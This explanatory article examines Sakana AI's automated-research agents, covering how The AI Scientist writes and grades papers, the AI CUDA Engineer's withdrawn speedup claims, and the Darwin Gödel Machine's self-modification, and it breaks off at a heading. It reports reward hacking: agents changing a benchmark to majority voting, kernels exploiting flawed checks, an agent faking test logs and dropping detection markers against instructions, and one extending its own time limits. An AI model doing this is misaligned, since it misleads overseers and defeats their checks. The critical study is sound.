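# Sakana AI and the debate on automating AI research

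## How The AI Scientist writes papers, and how good the papers are

Sakana AI is a Tokyo research company founded in July 2023 by David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones. Ha had led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, Ito had worked at Japan's foreign ministry, and Jones had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company is best known for its work on automated AI research, or AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up results. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps produce the next.

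Sakana released The AI Scientist, which writes whole research papers, in August 2024 with the preprint *The AI Scientist*. In 2025 it added the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes low-level code for graphics chips; the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program; and a second version of The AI Scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, described both versions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues) presented a successor that people can steer in October 2026.

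Each of these systems is an agent, a foundation model combined with a program that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Sakana contributed the program, called the scaffold, which includes the prompts, tools and workflow. The models came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sakana AI (2026) did not announce until October 2026 that it would pre-train its own language models.

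### From idea to manuscript

The first version of The AI Scientist starts from a code template, a working program that a person must supply. A typical template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system prompts a language model to vary and add to a growing archive of research ideas based on that program. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then checks each idea's novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work.

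For an idea that survives, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, each for up to two hours. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the code template for each experiment. If the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four more tries. The results go into a log, which Aider uses to fill in a blank conference paper template section by section. The system finds citations in up to 20 further rounds of searching and writes a reason for including each one. An AI reviewer then grades the finished paper.

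The second version doesn't use the template, so its ideas no longer have to stay close to human-written code. It first writes proposals that read like abstracts, then checks them against the literature and writes its first program from scratch. In the configuration Lu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 produces the ideas and criticises the code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o inspects the plots.

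The experiments pass through four stages. The first, a preliminary investigation, ends once a basic prototype runs. The second tunes the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. The third carries out the research plan, and the fourth runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The last two stages run until they use up their computing budget. According to the Nature text, tuning stops when the training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets. But according to the supplement to the preprint, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it stops when the new code beats the baseline on metrics that the language model chose right after it generated the idea. This second rule lets the system choose metrics that favor its idea.

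Within each stage, the system runs a tree search. Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its plan, script, results and figures. Claude writes the plan and the code, and the system runs the code. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if GPT-4o finds a plot misleading or badly labelled. It then extends several nodes in parallel. With a preset probability, it tries to repair a buggy node; otherwise, it tries to improve the node that GPT-4o rates as most promising. Some nodes only repeat an experiment with different random seeds, so that the paper can report a mean and a spread. At the end of the stage, a language model selects the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree. A paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce.

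A single run in the preprint shows how this can go wrong. It tested a training penalty meant to stop image classifiers from relying on a misleading cue such as colour. The main measure was accuracy on the group of images that the classifier handled worst. In the tuning stage, the penalty raised this from 94.4% to 95.4% on coloured digits and lowered it from 31.5% to 31.1% on coloured pictures of clothing. By the third stage, every method, including ordinary training, scored 100% on both datasets, so they could no longer be used to compare the methods. On a third dataset, of small photographs, the "multi-scale" variant of the penalty did worst, with 71.1% against 80.9% for ordinary training. Yet the vision model's summary of the plots described that variant as improving robustness, even though the figures contradicting this were in the same record. Such summaries go into the prompts for later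 attempts.

### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer because they wanted to grade far more papers than they could ask people to read. This part of The AI Scientist scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini the manuscript and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each of five separate calls to the model produces a review with an overall mark from 1 to 10. A sixth call fills the role of the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and makes the decision at a real conference.

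To validate it, the team compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini may have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, which it cannot have seen. The human baseline came from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions.

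| Who decides | Share of rejected papers accepted | Share of accepted papers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Random decision, 2025 papers | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts (the true-positive rate) and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects (the true-negative rate). On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer wrongly rejects 17% of the accepted papers and wrongly accepts 45% of the rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.83 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.69. Human committees accept 48% of the accepted papers and reject 83% of the rejected ones, which gives (0.48 + 0.83) / 2, or about 0.66.

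The totals are close, but the Automated Reviewer and the human committees make opposite kinds of errors. A human committee accepts about one in six of the papers that the other committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepts nearly half of rejected papers, and on the 2025 papers it did no better at this than random decisions. It makes up for this by rarely rejecting a paper that ICLR accepted. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that match ICLR's, was 0.65 on the older papers, the same as a reviewer would get by rejecting everything.

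In its announcement, Sakana AI also cited the F1 score, which was 0.62 for the automated reviewer and 0.49 for the human committees. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so it tends to favor reviewers who accept more papers, and random decisions on the 2025 papers score 0.48. Lu and colleagues warn that the ICLR and NeurIPS papers come from different pools and that the comparison is not exact.

The team had the Automated Reviewer grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and papers from newer models scored higher. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Sakana calls this a scaling law and expects later versions to be much more capable. Leniency in the reviewer could not explain the rise by itself, because it would raise scores for papers from older and newer models alike. But the same trend could appear if newer models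 wrote more persuasive papers around equally weak experiments, since the reviewer sees only the finished manuscript and was validated on papers written by people.

There is some evidence that the AI reviewer's marks reflect more than how well a paper is written. Lange and colleagues ran 70 research campaigns with the newer system and found a correlation of 0.44 between the resulting program's performance and the paper's mark, although there was hardly any link on one of the five tasks. But in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), several AI models reviewed 75 papers from five such systems, and some pairs of reviewers agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of about 0.32. The graph is good evidence that newer models write papers that o4-mini marks higher, but much weaker evidence that the research itself improved.

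### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues also tested the second version with human reviewers by submitting three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and pitfalls in deep learning. The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board agreed to this beforehand. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated.

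The team selected the three papers by hand, keeping the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. They did not edit the text or code. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at greater total cost. That is a fair response to doubts that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

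One paper, which reported a negative result, received marks of 6, 7 and 6 and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as they had agreed to do with any AI-generated paper regardless of the outcome. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, against 32% at the main conference, so three ordinary submissions would have yielded about two acceptances on average. The team also reviewed the papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Models older than o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the papers.

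### An outside test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the first, template-based version of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They ran it with the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and asked for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. They had expected to need only a prompt, but a bachelor's student spent about 15 hours writing the template, and they also had to supply two starting ideas.

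The system added ten ideas of its own, and its novelty check rated all twelve as new. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a well-known technique. Another was e-fold cross-validation, one of the testers' starting ideas. Semantic Scholar already listed papers on it under that name, but the system's manuscript cited none of them. Lu and colleagues count reuse of other people's ideas without credit among the risks of automated papers, and a keyword search that misses exact matches does little to prevent it.

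Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not repair its code. Some of those that ran were worthless. The e-fold experiment should have compared four settings, but the code used the same setting throughout and never reran the baseline, so the method appeared to outperform a competing method that it cannot, by design, outperform. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper had five references, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another described an energy-saving method as a success, although it cut training time from 116 to 115 seconds and used more memory.

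Beel and colleagues also tried the built-in reviewer, which erred towards rejecting papers, the opposite of the reviewer in Nature. It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. It also rejected all seven of the system's own papers, but didn't notice their most serious faults. This reviewer was earlier than the one in Nature and used a different model. Its developers had calibrated it on the text of 500 papers from ICLR 2022, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026). Ten human-written papers are too few to establish an error rate, but the contrast with the Nature reviewer suggests that an AI reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its model and set-up.

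The low price impressed the testers. Seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and the testers found Sakana's figure of about $15 per paper realistic for more demanding experiments. Each paper also took roughly three and a half hours of human work. They compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still called the system a significant leap forward.

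Their failure counts come from one template, one small dataset and a model from 2024, so they do not apply to the second version. But the second version has some of the same kinds of fault. Lu and colleagues report underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, inaccurate citations and a lack of methodological rigour among its common failures.

### The Agentic Scientist

The newest system checks its work during the search. For each hypothesis, one agent writes a contract with a plan and a list of criteria, and a second agent runs the experiments and has to show that it met the criteria. Several such pairs work in parallel and share what they learn. Other agents then run ablations, write the paper with a map from each claim to its source, and audit the text for overstatement.

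Sakana's researchers used a development version of The AI Scientist to write a paper on error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk after reviews of strong accept, weak reject and weak accept. The system found a way to extend error diffusion from two classes to many and ran most of the experiments. People chose the topic, the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) and the first criteria, and they applied the method to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. They corrected a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, because the results supported only "on par". They also removed citations that did not support the draft's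 claims and added a missing reference to the original work on error diffusion.

Only this paper went through outside peer review. In the fully autonomous campaigns, the same researchers found reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. They had asked the system to improve the training program for a language model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test, letting the language model answer several times and take a majority vote where the baseline had one attempt. This raised the score without improving the training. No criterion had ruled the change out, so the automatic checks did not flag it. The researchers discovered it when they went through the programs by hand, and the reported numbers alone would not have revealed it. The first AI Scientist had edited its code to extend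 its own time limits. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a 2026 article in PNAS by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah, is about the hidden pitfalls of autonomous AI scientists.

Lange and colleagues conclude that people still have to specify the task precisely and inspect results even after they pass every check. The system can draft simple tasks from a short brief, but on larger ones it may fail to produce a matching program and test, so people prepared the main evaluation's five tasks by hand. It has no reliable way to build state-of-the-art baselines from the literature, and none of its quality signals measures whether an idea is new. Lange and colleagues also leave it to researchers to disclose what the agents contributed and to decide whether a paper is fit to submit.

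## The AI CUDA Engineer and its withdrawn speedup claims

Code is easier to check than a research paper because a program can run the new code, compare its output with the old code's, and time both. Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, relied on such an automatic check, but the check was flawed.

The system writes CUDA kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics chip. Large models run them constantly, both in training and in use, so a faster kernel gets more work out of the same chips. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) put the worldwide savings from optimised kernels at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and it studies kernels because automating this work could speed up AI development. Clark (2025) made the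 same connection when he covered Sakana's system in *Import AI 401*, saying that better kernels make it cheaper and quicker to train the next models, which can then design better kernels.

### From PyTorch to a faster kernel

The system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) starts with an operation written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A language model first rewrites the operation as a function that takes the network's weights as explicit inputs. A model then translates this function into a kernel. The system compiles the kernel, runs it, and compares the output with PyTorch's. If the code fails to compile or gives a wrong answer, another model call summarises the error and the system repeats the translation using that summary. With this feedback, OpenAI's o1-preview translated about 92% of the 250 operations tested.

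The system then searches for faster kernels. The prompt contains up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest to show which changes helped. In each round, the system draws four new proposals from a pool of models that includes o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some prompts include a general strategy, and others include instructions to combine kernels that use different tricks. The system tests each proposal, times it on an H100 chip, and feeds the results into the next round. After ten rounds, or 40 kernels, it keeps the fastest correct one. It also stores its kernels in an archive and retrieves them as examples for similar operations. Each finished kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

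Speedup is the running time of the reference code divided by that of the new code, so a speedup of 2 halves the time. In ResNet-18, an image recognition network, one step adds two arrays and the next sets negative numbers to zero. The system merged these steps into one kernel, which moved less data to and from memory. Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported a speedup of 1.32 from this change and 1.44 after further changes.

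### The claim and the correction

Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but the median speedup in its own paper was 1.34 times over all 250 tasks and 1.52 times over the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. The announced speedups came from a handful of extreme cases, such as a 57-fold speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Sakana also released an archive of 30,615 kernels, 17,481 of which its tests had marked as correct.

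Outside users could not reproduce the claimed speedups. One kernel that Sakana had advertised as about 150 times faster ran about three times slower than the original code. An X user, main_horse, helped Sakana trace the problem to a flaw in the evaluation code, which some kernels had exploited to pass without a real test of correctness. This reward hacking did not require an instruction to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. A kernel with a false score can then serve as an example for later proposals.

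Sakana first admitted the exploit in an addition to the paper, saying it occurred in "a small percentage of cases". It soon issued a broader statement, which Halfacree (2025) quoted in a 24 February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, four days after the date on the paper. In that statement, Sakana changed the wording to "a number of cases" and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had strengthened its tests and would revise the paper, and wrote: "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha then told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level". In the paper's terms, that is a speedup of 1.1 to 2.

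A single false result distorts some averages more than others. In a hypothetical example, nine kernels have a speedup of 1.2 and a tenth has a false speedup of 100. The ordinary mean is (9 × 1.2 + 100) / 10, or about 11.1. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten values and takes the tenth root, is 1.87. Without the false result, both are 1.2. The median is 1.2 either way, so a few false results would have had little effect on the median in Sakana's paper. The claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times was more vulnerable because it rested on the most extreme results, where errors were most likely.

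### Flawed tasks and the corrected study

The evaluation code and the benchmark were both part of the problem. Sakana had taken its 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's paper, *KernelBench*, explains that the benchmark judges a kernel correct if its output matches the reference on random inputs. This check is unreliable when the answer hardly depends on the input. One of METR's examples is the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into fractions that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a kernel can skip the computation, return that constant, and pass.

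METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for this and related faults, such as outputs so close to zero that rounding errors obscure them. It tested its own kernel-writing agents on the remaining tasks plus 14 harder ones. The geometric mean of the best speedup for each task was 2.01, and the highest was 30. METR warned against reading even these results as automation of expert work. The PyTorch code in KernelBench is naive, and METR's agents never matched the sophistication of the best kernels written by people.

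In September 2025, Sakana published its corrected study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which credits METR with finding that about 40 KernelBench tasks were flawed. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an updated system with newer models on 200 of the tasks and got a mean speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 once they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The 1.49 figure falls within Ha's revised range, but it comes from a new run, so it doesn't measure how fast the February kernels were.

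The study also introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting weights and times it in more than one way. It covers both the forward pass, which computes a network's output, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training. The February system had handled only forward passes. On the new benchmark, the best kernels reached speedups of up to 2.5x on forward operations and less on backward ones. Language models screen proposed kernels before the slower hardware tests. They spotted incorrect kernels with 73% to 82% accuracy, depending on the type of error, which is good enough to save computing time but not to replace the tests.

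In *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed most of the faulty tasks instead of deleting them. They put the number METR had removed at 43. Many tasks had also been so short that the fixed delay in starting a kernel dominated the timing, so the developers enlarged the inputs, which lengthened one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. They added random tests that draw on several kinds of distribution, and a guideline for comparing results with the limits of the hardware. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a shorter measured time cannot have done the work. But many false speedups have measured times above this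 minimum, and the developers still recommend reading the code of any kernel that scores very well.

### Checking before and after release

Sakana could have caught the error before it announced anything. METR had published its list of faults in KernelBench six days before the date on Sakana's paper. METR had also thrown out a result that was "way too fast", apparently because of the same kind of exploit. Lange, Prasad and colleagues cited METR's filtering but kept all the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's. They wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy and exploitative code, but one of their most striking kernels failed as soon as an outsider timed it.

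On the other hand, outsiders could only do this because Sakana had released the kernels. METR notes that even companies that release their models' weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, don't publish the kernels they use to run them. An inflated speedup at such a company could go unnoticed by outsiders for years. Sakana also thanked the user who had helped, apologised within days and published new numbers. But in the abstract on its project page for the corrected study, Sakana blames loopholes in existing benchmarks and doesn't mention its own withdrawn claim.

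Sakana's openness is a good reason to trust its later corrections, and it explains why the error lasted days instead of months. But it is a weak defence of the announcement, because the checks that exposed the error were easy and Sakana could have run them first. Outside checking also tends to find spectacular errors and miss less striking ones.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's kernel-writing system with Sakana's on 59 KernelBench problems. For each problem, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct in Sakana's archive. If it judged that the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's existing routines, it moved on to the next fastest. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 problems, though 24 of the accepted kernels had minor faults. It rejected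 every candidate for five problems, and the archive had no correct kernel for the other two.

Most of the 398 rejections could come from the five problems without an acceptable kernel, since the archive has about 70 kernels marked correct per task. The rejections therefore don't show that most of the archive is bad. The 52 accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13, based on Sakana's own timings because Hari and colleagues did not rerun the kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues had proposed the archive as training data for future models, but a model trained on it without such filtering could learn the exploits along with the legitimate techniques.

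### How common the problem is

Other AI systems have also gamed their tests. Hari and colleagues found that their best geometric mean speedup would have risen from 2.85 to 5.34 without filtering, and that their stronger models gamed the tests more often. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from kernel-writing agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault was computing at a lower numerical precision than the task required. Sakana's Darwin Gödel Machine also produced reward hacking.

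*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 study, measured the problem with three leading models in five agent configurations on KernelBench and on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. The agents repeatedly improved their code against a public set of tests, and the code was then scored on a hidden set. In 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score rose without any gain on the hidden tests. The share grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

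These percentages are much higher than the 14.5% in *SOL-ExecBench*, largely because the ICLR study also counts code that merely fits the public tests too closely as reward hacking, even if it exploits no flaw in the evaluation. The increase with more steps matters more for systems like Sakana's, which get their results by running longer searches. A longer search produces more real improvements but also gives the system more chances to find a false one.

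Prompting models not to cheat has had mixed results. In the ICLR study, prompting agents to criticise their own work cut reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made reward hacking worse. When Hari and colleagues told a weaker model not to game the tests, the number of gamed attempts fell in two of four set-ups and rose in the other two, from 50 to 95 in one of them.

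Better tests look more promising. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the Sakana episode as a failure of the measurement procedure and proposes testing kernels on input sizes the system has never seen. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a set-up that inspects the code before running it and isolates the reference answer from the new kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used hidden tests and a faster PyTorch baseline. An audit by two language models led to six confirmed cases of reward hacking among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. The audit may have missed some, but the result suggests that hidden tests remove most false speedups.

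## The Darwin Gödel Machine and recursive self-improvement

In May 2025, Sakana and Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia released the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system that, unlike the AI CUDA Engineer, searches for better versions of its own code instead of other people's.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the Gödel machine as a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. The proof has to account for every later change the program might make to itself. The program can change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

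Such proofs are out of reach for an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent set up to work with other tools. The DGM therefore relies on testing instead of proof, making a change and running the new version on a coding benchmark. A test provides much weaker assurance than a proof, since it covers only a sample of tasks and none of the later changes. The search can also get stuck on a version that no small change improves, even though much better versions exist. To avoid this, the DGM keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them.

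### One cycle

The archive starts with a single coding agent, which has a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each cycle begins by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with weights. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can edit code, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of selection is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance.

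The parent then needs an idea for a change. According to the paper's main text, the parent analyses its own test logs, but according to the appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does this. It reads the log of a failed task, the agent's code and the benchmark's private tests, then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code to carry out the request. Showing o1 the private tests makes cheating possible, because a request could include the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

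The child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents go on to 200 in total. A child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run qualified. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

### Results after 80 iterations

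Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and people have checked that the problems can be solved. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages, and the agents used o3-mini for these. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

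Three variants of the system show which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here are from the 50 tasks used in the search, where the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

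The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on those 50 tasks but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from picking the agent that happened to do best on the 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result may be a little high for the same reason, since it was measured on at most 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The improvements carried over to other models, but unevenly. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved on that benchmark scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting agent, and 33.0% against 23.0% with o3-mini. The agent evolved on Polyglot barely beat the starting agent when the model was changed, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sakana AI called the improvements "broadly transferable" in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*,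 which fits the SWE-bench agent much better than the Polyglot one. The SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. This is probably the best evidence that the DGM found generally useful tools.

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement and the version without an archive each cost $10,000.

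### How much of this is recursive

The DGM meets the definition of recursive self-improvement in a narrow sense, because improved agents write the next agents. But only the scaffold changes. The foundation model stays frozen, so the system can make better use of the model's abilities but can't raise them. The agents also can't edit the archive, the selection rule or the tests. The human-written instructions that o1 follows to look for improvements stay the same too.

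The claim also depends on the assumption, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying the agent is a coding task. A better editing tool, for instance, helps the agent change its own files as much as any others.

The results of the version without self-improvement partly support the assumption. That version, in which a fixed agent edits the others, reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, achieving 19 of the 30 points that the full DGM gained. The evidence for recursion is the remaining 11 points and a 10-point gap on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is unlikely to be chance, since three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system cost more than twice as much to run, but the cheaper version's gains tapered off early, so more money might not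 have helped it.

This comparison shows that the improved agents were better at making changes than the first agent, but not that each generation was better at it than the last, which accelerating self-improvement would require. The results could look much the same if most of the advantage came from an early fix to a crude editor.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They ran the DGM with newer models and compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. Giving more weight to agents with more test results, they found a correlation of 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. Noise in the scores probably weakened the correlations somewhat, but an agent's benchmark score is at best a rough guide to how well its descendants will do.

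### A perfect score without a solution

The DGM also produced a clear case of reward hacking, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call objective hacking. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a long record of earlier steps, it sometimes invented a log of a successful test run without running any tests. The agent then read this log as part of its own record and treated the code as tested.

The team asked the DGM to stop its agents from inventing tool results. Their scaffold added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. The maximum score was 2. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 with genuine measures, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers to the log, against explicit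 instructions, so the detector missed the test runs that the agent was still inventing.

A search that returned its highest scorer would have returned the second agent. As with the AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups, people had to read the code to find out how the agent got its score. Sakana points out that the DGM's record of every change made the cheat easy to catch, which is fair for a run of 150 agents and a change of a few lines. The team had already hidden the detection code because they found that agents hacked more often when they could see it, but hiding it evidently didn't prevent the hacking.

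### Successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Schmidhuber's group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, chooses each parent by the test results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the family passed by the number it took. If an agent passed 4 of 10 tests and its two children passed 7 of 10 each, the family's score is 18/30, or 0.6, although the agent's own score is 0.4. Wang and colleagues proved that knowing the true value of a family's future success would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices, under assumptions that include repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources. The estimate from past tests has no such guarantee, but it predicted descendants' success better than the DGM's measure did, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.63.

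The practical gain was mostly in efficiency. With the same models and 800 test attempts each, the new method scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. But the new method used 517 hours of processor time, compared with the DGM's 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised a GPT-5 mini agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. This gain was much smaller than the DGM's 30 points, but the starting agent was much stronger. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks.

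*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addressed another limit of the DGM by letting the system rewrite its procedure for finding improvements. Jenny Zhang, the lead author of both this paper and the DGM paper, did this work at Meta. On Polyglot, the new system's gains were comparable to the DGM's. The two systems differed when the team moved their agents to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents evolved with a version of the DGM adapted by hand for reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots produced no improvement in 50 iterations. Hyperagents evolved on the same two jobs reached a score of 0.63. Transferring only their improvement procedure gave 0.62, so the procedure included generally useful techniques, such as keeping notes on what had worked.

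This is better evidence of improvement in the ability to improve than anything in the DGM paper. However, after 200 iterations the experienced hyperagents scored 0.64 and one that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience gave them a head start but perhaps no other advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement, and in their main experiments people still set the selection rule and the tests. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which goes further by evolving a reviewer together with the coding agent.

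Comparing scores across these systems is not very informative. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a successor with 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, but that system uses a newer model. The benchmark itself is also in doubt. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws weaken claims about the agents' absolute performance, but they matter less for the DGM's before-and-after comparison, since both agents ran on the same model and faced the same tests.

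### The RSI Lab and Anthropic's warning

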